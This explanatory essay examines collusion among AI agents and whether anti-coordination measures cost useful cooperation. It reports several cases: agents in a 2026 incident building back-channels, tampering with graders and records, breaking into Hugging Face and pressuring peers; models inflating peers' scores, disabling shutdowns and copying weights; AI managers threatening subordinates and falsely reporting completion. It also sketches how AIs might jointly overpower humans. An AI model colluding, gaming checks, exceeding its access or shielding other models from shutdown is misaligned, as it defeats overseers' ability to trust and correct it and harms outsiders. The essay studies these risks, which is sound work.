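# Blocking harmful coordination among AI agents without losing useful cooperation

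## Coordination, cooperation and collusion among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. Companies now run agents in groups, where they can write to one another, share files and divide up work. The same abilities could let them act together against the people they should serve, or against outsiders. Researchers have therefore proposed limits on what agents may exchange, remember or agree on. Such limits may also hinder joint work and the agreements that keep agents from damaging one another's work.

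### Agents, principals and swarms

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "agent" and "principal" in roughly this way, and concede that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. They also note that software is easy to duplicate, so the cost of training one model can be spread over millions of running copies. A swarm is many agents working at the same time on one task or in one environment. Anyone who already has a capable model can assemble a swarm mostly by paying for computing time.

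Agents meet in two settings. In one, a single developer or company runs all of them, often as copies of one model. Hammond and colleagues suggest several reasons to use multiple agents this way. Parts of a task may have to happen separately and simultaneously, the whole may be too complex for one agent to manage, or the principal may want some agents to succeed where others fail. In the other setting, agents of different principals meet in a market or on shared infrastructure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the developer of the Claude models, predicts a steep rise in such encounters. It reports that current agents work together well when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

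*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction between "vertical" coordination problems, where the machine ought to serve a clear principal, and "horizontal" ones, where several principals have preferences that count. The distinction matters for who can impose a restriction. A developer can cut the message channel between its own agents, but a firm cannot do that to its rivals' agents, so in that case the restriction has to come from the platform, a contract or the law. The two settings overlap, since copies of one model may work for competing firms, and one company may give its own agents conflicting tasks.

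### One act under three descriptions

Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another's, with or without an agreement and whether the result is good or bad. Cooperation is coordination that leaves the agents, or their principals, better off than if each agent had acted separately. Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the agreement or keeps the agents' principals from getting what they want. Because collusion is a kind of cooperation, the two can be hard to tell apart. An agreement to divide up work or territory, for example, can fit any of the three definitions.

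Anthropic's experiments give an example of plain coordination. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the study, reports that adding agents did not automatically make a group more efficient when the parts of a task depended on one another. A group might reduce clashes by completely separating its members' work, which left each agent isolated. Agents that split a job this way have coordinated their actions, but not necessarily to anyone's benefit.

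In a second experiment, dividing the labour did help. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a common forum, and told them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could review one another's findings, while another agent judged whether each flaw was new and real. Over time they built tools and specialised. With Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, the swarm found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), according to 冷眸; agents searching in parallel without contact found 21 using about 6.5 million. These totals overstate the swarm's advantage, because about half of its finds lay outside the core directories to which the separate agents were restricted. Within those directories, both approaches used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Still, only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the swarm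 found many that the separate agents had missed. This was cooperation, because it served the principal's goal of finding flaws and harmed nobody outside the arrangement.

The clearest case of collusion comes from human business. In 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined 329 million euros for running a cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recounts that the two firms agreed not to poach each other's employees, exchanged sensitive commercial information and divided geographic markets between them. Two AI agents choosing cities for rival firms could make the same agreement, and both firms might be delighted with it even though their customers would be harmed.

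Agents can also collude within a system where they all nominally work for one principal. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing such systems, models this collusion as a gap between two objectives. The designer wants the whole group to maximise one function, while a coalition of at least two agents pursues a different, hidden one and still takes part in the common procedure. An example would be a few bug-hunting agents reserving the easy files for themselves to improve their own scores.

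In all of these cases the agents might exchange the same message, such as "you take that half, I take this one". The cases differ in who loses from the agreement and what the principals wanted, and the message may not include either fact. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the "boundary problem".

### What the definition of collusion leaves out

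Definitions of collusion differ on what else it requires. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) requires both secrecy and an attempt to get around the rules or objectives of a system's designer. Other definitions are broader. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, describes collusion simply as undesired cooperation, and the Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop summary, describes it as cooperation between AI agents that affects humans negatively.

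Foxabbott and colleagues offered a formal version in 2023, which Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, set out and criticise. Foxabbott's group started from the usual ingredients (a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at others' expense) and dropped the first two, on the ground that the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it or mean it. Write π for the way all parties behave at first, π′ for some other way, and U for how well a party does. The change from π to π′ is *weakly collusive* if

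U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j, and U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i.

It is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Rose and colleagues object that the formula assumes every agent's utility is known, and language models may not have coherent utilities. Their working definition is based on actions instead: a group colludes when its members have communicated and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. Communication includes watching what other agents have done.

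That last clause covers much of what economists call tacit collusion, which agents reach without exchanging messages, by observing and anticipating one another's actions. For example, 冷眸 reports that agents in Anthropic's experiments arrived at collusive prices through public signals, though they had no direct way to communicate. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will hold for AI systems, which can communicate in ways quite unlike ours. There is good reason, then, for the definition to require neither secrecy nor messages. A cartel that operates in the open harms its customers as much as a hidden one. But the wider definition depends on judgements about harm and about what the principals wanted, and people can dispute both.

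### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. One of these, miscoordination, occurs when agents have the same goal but cannot align their behaviour. The team demonstrated it by training one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Each model drove well by its own convention, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

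Conflict, broadly defined, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals when another possible outcome would have been better for at least one agent and worse for none. Anthropic created such a conflict by asking three copies of one model to port the same program to three different programming languages, without telling any copy about the others. *ИИ-агенты Anthropic начали воевать друг с другом* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes copies that disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts to kill rival processes and disguised their own code. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did not try to negotiate. Copies of the newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, with apologies in the shared code history and offers to settle the choice of language by a performance contest.

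The third failure, collusion, arises where people want agents to compete, or at least not to work together in a particular way. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The researchers read this as strong evidence that the algorithms, which were far simpler than today's agents, had adapted to collude. They expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

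A remedy for collusion can make miscoordination and conflict worse. Agents with a common goal avoid miscoordination most easily when one announces what it will do and the rest follow. Agents with different goals avoid conflict through trust, credible commitments and some insight into one another's plans. But the Cooperative AI Foundation lists restricting communication among the remedies for collusion it would like to fund, and Idowu and colleagues add removing shared memory, changing agents' pseudonyms and limiting agents to one-off encounters. Anthropic's three copies probably could not have offered one another a truce without a common code history to write in, though only an experiment that closed the channel could confirm this. Mixing models from different developers may also make these failures worse, even though it leaves communication alone. Idowu and colleagues recommend it, citing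 evidence that diversity reduces collusion among language-model agents, but the two drivers failed because their training differed.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a standard model of why agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different firms and share a computing cluster. Each can cooperate by keeping to a fair share, or cheat by taking as much as it can. They choose once, at the same time. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

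| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cheat, and although neither has made a mistake, the cluster jams and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had cooperated.

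Communication alone does not solve the problem, because an agent that has promised restraint still gains by breaking its promise. Agents also need something that makes them keep their promises, such as a binding commitment, a penalty, or further rounds in which the other side can retaliate. Hammond and colleagues mention that near-identical agents could also cooperate without communicating. Some decision theorists argue that such an agent should cooperate because its opponent will probably make the same choice. The likely results are then 3 each if both cooperate or 1 each if both defect.

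The same payoffs can apply when the two agents set prices for rival shops. Here "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "cheat" means undercutting. The customers want the lower right-hand cell, where both shops undercut and earn 1. A move from there to 3 each is weakly collusive in Foxabbott's sense, with the customers as victims. It is not strongly collusive, because each shop would still gain by undercutting in a single round. Anything that would help the agents out of the jam on the cluster would also help the shops keep their prices high.

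### The argument that restrictions cost cooperation

An anti-coordination measure is any restriction or incentive meant to stop agents from acting together. A blanket measure removes an ability, such as communication, regardless of what agents use it for, while a selective measure targets harmful coordination and is meant to leave the rest alone. The most serious harm these measures address is collective power-seeking, in which agents jointly gain access, resources or influence that nobody authorised. Agents can do this through a back-channel, a way of exchanging information that the operators did not provide or approve. OpenAI's agents built back-channels in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

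The case that the two aims conflict runs as follows.

1. Collective power-seeking needs certain abilities, among them communicating, keeping shared memory and making agreements that hold.
2. Anti-coordination measures work by removing those abilities.
3. Useful cooperation needs the same abilities.
4. So anti-coordination measures cost useful cooperation.

Dafoe and colleagues count communication and commitment among the key capabilities for cooperation, along with understanding other agents and having institutions such as norms and legal systems. They acknowledge that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others and that some of these skills are close to those used for coercion. Idowu and colleagues say that limits on communication may prevent collusion but also hinder legitimate work on shared tasks. Participants in the Foresight Institute workshop likewise noted that preventing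 collusion could disrupt desired cooperation.

The premises are factual claims, and each could fail separately. Power-seeking might require less than the first premise states, for instance if near-copies can act together without communicating. A selective measure that worked would be an exception to the second. The third holds only if the abilities are the same in degree as well as in kind, since joint work might be possible through a narrow, supervised channel where a conspiracy would not be. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much useful work would be lost. It would be true whether a measure reduced a swarm's output by one per cent or by half.

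## Why anyone would stop AI agents from coordinating

Losing some useful cooperation might be acceptable if restrictions prevent serious harm. People who favour restrictions mostly worry about two harms. Agents working together may break into places that a single agent could not reach, and AI systems that developers use to check other AI systems may side with them instead. The second worry is older, and it arose from a proposal for making AI safer.

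### Drexler's proposal

In 2022, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems that nobody trusts. He was considering question-answering systems that far outperform human experts. One system would propose an answer or a design, several others would look for faults in it, and a dishonest proposal would have to get past all of them. No single system would have to be reliable, because the reliability would come from how people arranged the systems.

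The scheme fails if the proposer and the critics collude. Drexler complained that many researchers assumed very capable systems would collude, and so neglected designs with several components. He thinks the difficulty of colluding varies widely and depends mostly on conditions that designers control. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), adding that collusion tends to get harder as the systems' knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. His original argument listed six pairs of conditions that affect the difficulty.

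| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| Defectors | a partial conspiracy is enough | one defector ruins it |
| Similarity | the systems share histories and objectives | their histories differ and some objectives conflict |
| Communication | any system can reach any other | information flows through a few fixed channels |
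| Repetition | the systems decide repeatedly and observe one another | each decides once and sees little |
| Knowledge | all of them know that these conditions hold | they lack knowledge of their strategic situation |

Drexler added that engineers often want the conditions in the right-hand column for other reasons. Different models propose a wider range of answers than copies of one model do, and a model that keeps no memory between questions gives more stable results. The lack of a shared clock also makes it harder for agents to act simultaneously or in a careful sequence.

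Several entries in that column are measures against coordination: narrow channels, no memory of earlier dealings, and no repeated encounters. They are part of the safety mechanism in Drexler's scheme, because a critic that can make a private deal with the proposer offers no assurance. Drexler claimed only that *some* arrangements of highly capable systems resist collusion, so finding one that doesn't would not refute him.

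### Yudkowsky's doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, answered him. Yudkowsky saw "a certain hubris" in imagining that people could get twenty systems, all much more intelligent than themselves, to betray one another when each system would do better if they cooperated. He also sketched a way for the systems to cooperate without exchanging messages. Each could simulate the range of other systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Near-copies might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by similar reasoning, but here the systems need not be copies.

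Nor do they need the same goals. A participant whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed gave the example of two AI systems that each want control of the universe. Say that control is worth 1 to a system and anything else is worth 0. If the two fail to cooperate, people switch both off and each gets 0. If they overpower people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

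So both prefer to cooperate, although only one can win in the end. The incentive disappears if their goals are exact opposites, so that a rival's victory counts as −1. The coin toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, no better than shutdown. Drexler's list includes conflicting objectives, but Yudkowsky thought that giving two systems exactly opposite goals would take far more control over their goals than current training methods provide.

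The calculation assumes that people are the AIs' common enemy. Another participant objected that an AI has no more reason to ally with a second AI against people than with people against the second AI. Yudkowsky replied that such a bargain requires each side to predict the other's reasoning, which AIs could do with one another but people could not do with them.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not offer one. He accepted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector, and that weaker systems built by present methods might well fail to cooperate. But he asked what people could do with those weaker systems that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler thought the weaker systems could help build up physical and technical defences first, which would limit the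 effect of whatever later systems planned.

That leaves the two men closer than their opening positions suggest. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether systems can be capable enough to be useful and still unable to collude, which neither could settle by argument. Drexler conceded that, for some purposes, designers must treat several copies of a single model as one source of information, since the copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question. In the largest real case so far, most of the group were copies of a single model.

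### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and a known flaw in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken with the assigned flaw. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents while doing so.

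METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of their behaviour. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those 700 were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

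Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted the board's first message, a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They held off using this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine the transcript, the record of each agent's actions, and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, but hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool it.

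The attack grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it found a way to extract data from one of the company's servers. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. By that afternoon about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face, and by early on 12 July the agents had reached private repositories and database records. Around then, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

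### How the agents divided the work

Nobody organised these agents. One of them, which had a large computing budget, found that it had the same task as the agent that had started the board. It took over that agent's notes and began assigning work of three kinds: replacing the target software with an easier version, tampering with the records, and tampering with the grading. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. In the Hugging Face attack, different agents took the lead and sorted participants into "lanes".

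The agents also developed rules for shared property. An agent could own a file or a system, place a hold on it, or veto another agent's plan. Once, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate tested its own copy, looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and uploaded that copy when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. Another time, an agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when, predictably, none arrived. Confusion over names led at least 19 agents to sign their messages cryptographically, although METR also found an agent that seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature.

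OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, yet they communicated, made commitments and formed simple institutions, all of which Dafoe and colleagues list as cooperative capabilities. But one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's assignments so readily. METR did not investigate this.

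### Taking risks for the group, and declining to

Some of the group's experiments could ruin an agent's chances at its own task. An agent might disable the software it was supposed to attack to see whether the group's easier version would replace it. If the easier version did not load, the agent had nothing left to work on. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer, sometimes by pressuring them heavily. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent apparently decided to go through with it. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

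The agents often called this altruism in their written reasoning. But many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag improperly and expected the imaginary examiner to fail them. One agent with a very large budget remaining reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps already near zero, which made the sacrifice rational. The agent that first proposed one of the riskier experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the danger to its task too great. Pure selfishness doesn't explain the agents' behavior either. They regularly shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and METR noticed no agents free-riding by using others' work while contributing nothing of general use.

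Few agents declined. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. An agent with access to someone's email credentials asked the board whether it might write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. Far more often, agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none of them did so.

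Drexler's table helps to explain why the few refusals made no difference. He expected large numbers of agents to hinder collusion only where one defector can ruin it, as an honest critic can by reporting that an answer is false. The attack on Hugging Face did not need every agent to take part. Agents that refused stood aside, and some saw no obvious way to reach a person. Most of the other conditions were also in the table's left-hand column, since the agents were mostly copies of one model, wrote to one another freely and dealt with one another for days. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but the isolation failed. The incident confirms that collusion is easy in the circumstances Drexler warned about, but it does not show whether collusion would fail in those he recommended.

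### What the coordination achieved

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest was learning part of how their answers were scored. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch what the scorer does next. But it could arrange for information to reach the agents still running after it stopped, and one agent revealed the beginning of the exact command that ran the scorer this way. A lone agent could not have done the same, even with more skill or time, because no other agent would have been left to receive the information.

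Yet the group never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some of it certainly distracted them. Agents set off false alarms and had to apologise for them, overwrote one another's work, and hurried their plans because of a confident but wrong prediction about when their systems would reset. Perhaps their worst mistake was the shared belief in a second check. An agent that just submitted its calculated flag would have passed, but agents on the board sometimes warned newcomers not even to look at theirs.

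The attackers' confusion made no difference to Hugging Face. Agents that coordinate badly can still harm outsiders, whether or not they get what they want. It is harder to tell how much of the damage came from coordination. A single agent found both the credentials and the first way in, and another gained deeper access the same day, after many agents had started working on the problem. To know how far one agent would have got alone, we would need a comparison with equally capable agents kept strictly apart.

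The evidence also has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. They saw no sign of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The counts of agents and messages come from searches of the records, so they deserve more confidence than the account of what the agents were trying to do.

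### From passing a test to gaining power

For that account, METR had its analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
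| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Power over people is not on the list, but the attack still counts as collective power-seeking, whatever the agents' reasons. It is harder to say whether we can learn anything from it about a more dangerous kind, in which agents keep what they have gained and resist attempts to remove them.

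One argument for stopping agents from coordinating is that access and credentials are useful for almost any goal. Two-thirds of the sampled agents wanted them in general, beyond any particular use, and some wrote that they wanted to build up the group's overall abilities. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further, speaking for herself. She thinks another jump of the same size in the scale, ambition and deceptiveness of such behaviour could lead agents to maintain a hidden group of running copies inside an AI company. The group could recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gain power as the company handed more of its work to AI. In late August 2026 she expected agents to be capable of the first step, setting up such a group, within about six months. On this view the agents' original motive hardly matters, because even agents that only want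 to pass tests would do better if nobody could stop them cheating.

However, the agents' aims were narrow and short-lived. The main early coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once the search turned up no link to the ExploitGym targets. Agents often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they aimed to avoid detection by people. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent reported to the board that the credential no longer worked, and another mistook the failure for an overloaded server and decided to wait. Cotra herself accepts that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to carry out long-term plans. The setting was also unusual, because the agents were assigned to hack and many of their tasks were impossible. Solvable tasks and a clear explanation of the grading might have removed most of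 the motive without limiting communication.

These objections are convincing against the claim that the incident was an attempted takeover. They weaken the case for restriction less, because that case does not depend on agents wanting power. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers to try to pass an exam, and a developer can't easily foresee every ordinary goal that might lead a group of agents to do something similar. Cotra's forecast, by contrast, depends on agents that hide from people and plan for the long term, and the investigation did not cover whether these agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

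### Models that protect other models

The agents on the message board were all, in a sense, taking the same test, whereas Drexler's scheme depends on the relationship between a critic and the system it judges. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an honest judgement would lead to the other system's shutdown. They call the tendency to protect the other system "peer-preservation".

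*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes scenarios that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz built around a fictional AI company. A model had to grade another model's work or manage the server holding the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Doing the job faithfully would get the other model shut down. The instructions did not mention protecting the other model, and the tested model learned about their relationship only from documents it came across while working.

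Kahn lists seven models in the study, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, and the abstract of the conference paper adds an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5. All of them protected the other model at least some of the time. They raised its scores above the threshold for shutdown, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. Some cheated in their grading only when they thought nobody was watching. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good history with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are the most striking results, not averages. The behaviour was stronger towards trusted peers, but all seven models showed some of it even towards peers they had worked badly with.

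Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would shut down a peer, called doing so unethical, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. An open refusal is a nuisance to whoever runs the system, but they can at least see that something is wrong, whereas an inflated score leaves them believing that the check worked.

The instructions might have pushed the models into misbehaving. Kahn reports that this happened in earlier Google DeepMind experiments, where models schemed to avoid their own shutdown but almost stopped doing so once the prompts no longer stressed how important the goal was. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, says her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also repeated the weight-copying scenario in software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied weights frequently.

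Song told Kahn that her team did not know what caused the behaviour. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that it implies neither sentience nor friendship, and gives two more likely explanations: models may imitate the loyalty they find in human writing, or they may generalise their training against causing harm to include deleting another model. Critics suspect that the models recognised the test as artificial and adjusted their behaviour to it. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a secondhand source, reports that criticism and quotes Yujin Potter as saying that her team never claimed the models had a genuine motive to preserve their peers.

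*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed the core findings with five of the original models, including the stronger effect for peers with a good shared history. But the models' behaviour did not differ significantly when the replication replaced the AI that might be shut down with a human employee who might be fired. This fits a general reluctance to cause someone's removal better than it fits a special bond between AI systems. Drexler's scheme would still suffer, because lenient AI examiners would harm it as much as conspiring ones.

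The protection was not strictly collusion, because the protected model did nothing and may not have known about it. The critic acted alone on what it had read in a file, so cutting every channel between the two models would not have stopped it. Hiding their shared history should help somewhat, because the effect was weaker between models without a good history together. If the models were explicitly conspiring, cutting the channels would probably matter more than hiding the history.

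Models also do not side with one another in every role. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) tested what a model does as a manager when a subordinate model refuses a task. Anthropic's models did not threaten the subordinate, but every other developer's models did, and Grok and Gemini also lied by saying the task was complete. Gemini models had been among the most protective in the Berkeley experiments. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemini, but the contrast suggests that how a model treats other models depends heavily on the role people give it.

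## What anti-coordination measures remove, and why useful cooperation needs it too

Agents need some way to coordinate, whether to protect one another from shutdown or to cheat on a test, and an operator can take it away without knowing their purpose. The blanket measures that researchers have proposed and companies have tried affect seven abilities.

| Ability | Ways to remove it | Useful activity that needs it |
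|---|---|---|
| Communication | close channels, shorten messages, allow only fixed formats | checking one another's work |
| Shared files and memory | separate the agents' storage, erase their records | taking over a long job from another agent |
| Recognising and remembering other agents | change pseudonyms, hide identities | refusing orders from strangers |
| Repeated dealings | limit agents to one-off encounters | keeping a truce |
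| Binding commitments | refuse to hold deposits or enforce agreements | sharing scarce computing time |
| Similarity of models and goals | mix models, set conflicting goals | making compatible choices without messages |
| Group size | cap the number of agents, or add competitors | searching a large body of code |

### Communication

Agents that cannot exchange messages have to guess what the others will do, and they cannot agree on a price, assign tasks or pass on a stolen password. Idowu and colleagues also suggest a milder limit, confining messages to what the task requires and filtering or restricting free-form text. They expect legitimate work to continue under this limit, but that depends on the operator knowing in advance what the task requires.

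Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied agents whose channel was too narrow for their job. Two agents each checked a piece of Python code, then judged whether the other had done its check properly. A rule allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log, which was 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but the channel carried only two rounds of 200 characters. The agents could obey the rule only by rejecting everything, but they earned points for verdicts that matched the truth, so accepting usually scored higher. Pairs learned to accept each other's summaries, which Cahyono counts as collusion because it defeats the operator's rule.

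Cahyono then planted faulty work and told colluding pairs that the limit on communication no longer applied. The agents read the full logs and wrongly accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The limit had caused the agents to break the rules, and they stopped once it was lifted. The collusion was mild, since the agents were waiving a rule that made their job impossible. Still, an operator who responded by tightening the limit would have made honest checking even harder.

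### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI faced the same choice on a larger scale after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had already intended to isolate agents from one another in most training and evaluation runs, and to let them delegate work and exchange messages in only a fraction of runs. The agents got around this by using Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, to write files for one another. OpenAI had given them access to it so that they could install the software they needed.

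OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an emergency response in which, on 20 July, staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used as a message board. Staff also blocked the affected research environment's access to Artifactory, cutting the agents off from a source of software, and later removed the service from the environment altogether. At first, they denied every workload there outbound access to the network.

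The longer-term changes combine blanket and selective measures. High-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. These barriers apply regardless of what agents might communicate. The selective measures target misconduct. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

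OpenAI trains its frontier models to launch a few subagents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them through an official tool, because this makes the models faster. It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. In rare cases, agents without the tool found a note another agent had left, often as a reminder to itself, and realised they could use the same place to collaborate. During one training run that contributed to the main attacking model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

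If OpenAI is right about the cause, useful and harmful coordination rely on the same learned habit as well as the same channel. Agents that had learned to collaborate when invited also collaborated without an invitation. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's own review after the event, and testing the explanation properly would require comparison with a similar model trained without the official tool.

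### Memory and identity

Erasing memory prevents agents from keeping old bargains or punishing those who broke them. In Cahyono's experiment, it reduced collusion more than removing the points that gave agents an incentive to collude. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted unverified work in two episodes, then continued from that point under different conditions. When the agents knew the points had stopped, pairs of GPT-6-Luna still colluded in 56% of episodes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 100% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 97%. Wiping both agents' memories brought the rate to zero for every pair.

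Deleting part of the memory was much less reliable. Cahyono removed either the past chat, the agents' private reflections or the reasons they had received with each reward, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the chat, but DeepSeek colluded almost as before whichever part was missing. An operator who cannot tell which part of the memory sustains the collusion may have to delete everything, including what the agents have learned about their work. The message board in the Hugging Face attack let agents keep notes, build on one another's discoveries and pool computing power, and a team of agents on a long research project needs its shared files for much the same purposes.

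Changing pseudonyms should also weaken bargains, because an agent cannot reward or punish a partner it cannot find again. But not all collusion depends on a particular partner. Cahyono replaced one colluder with a fresh agent under the same name and stopped the reward. The new agent always rejected unverified work, while the remaining colluder went on accepting it in 73%, 99% or 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Telling the GPT-6-Luna colluder about the replacement made no difference. Cahyono thinks the colluder had come to believe that a summary was enough evidence, whoever sent it. Hiding identities would do little to change such a belief, though it could greatly weaken a cartel that relies on retaliation.

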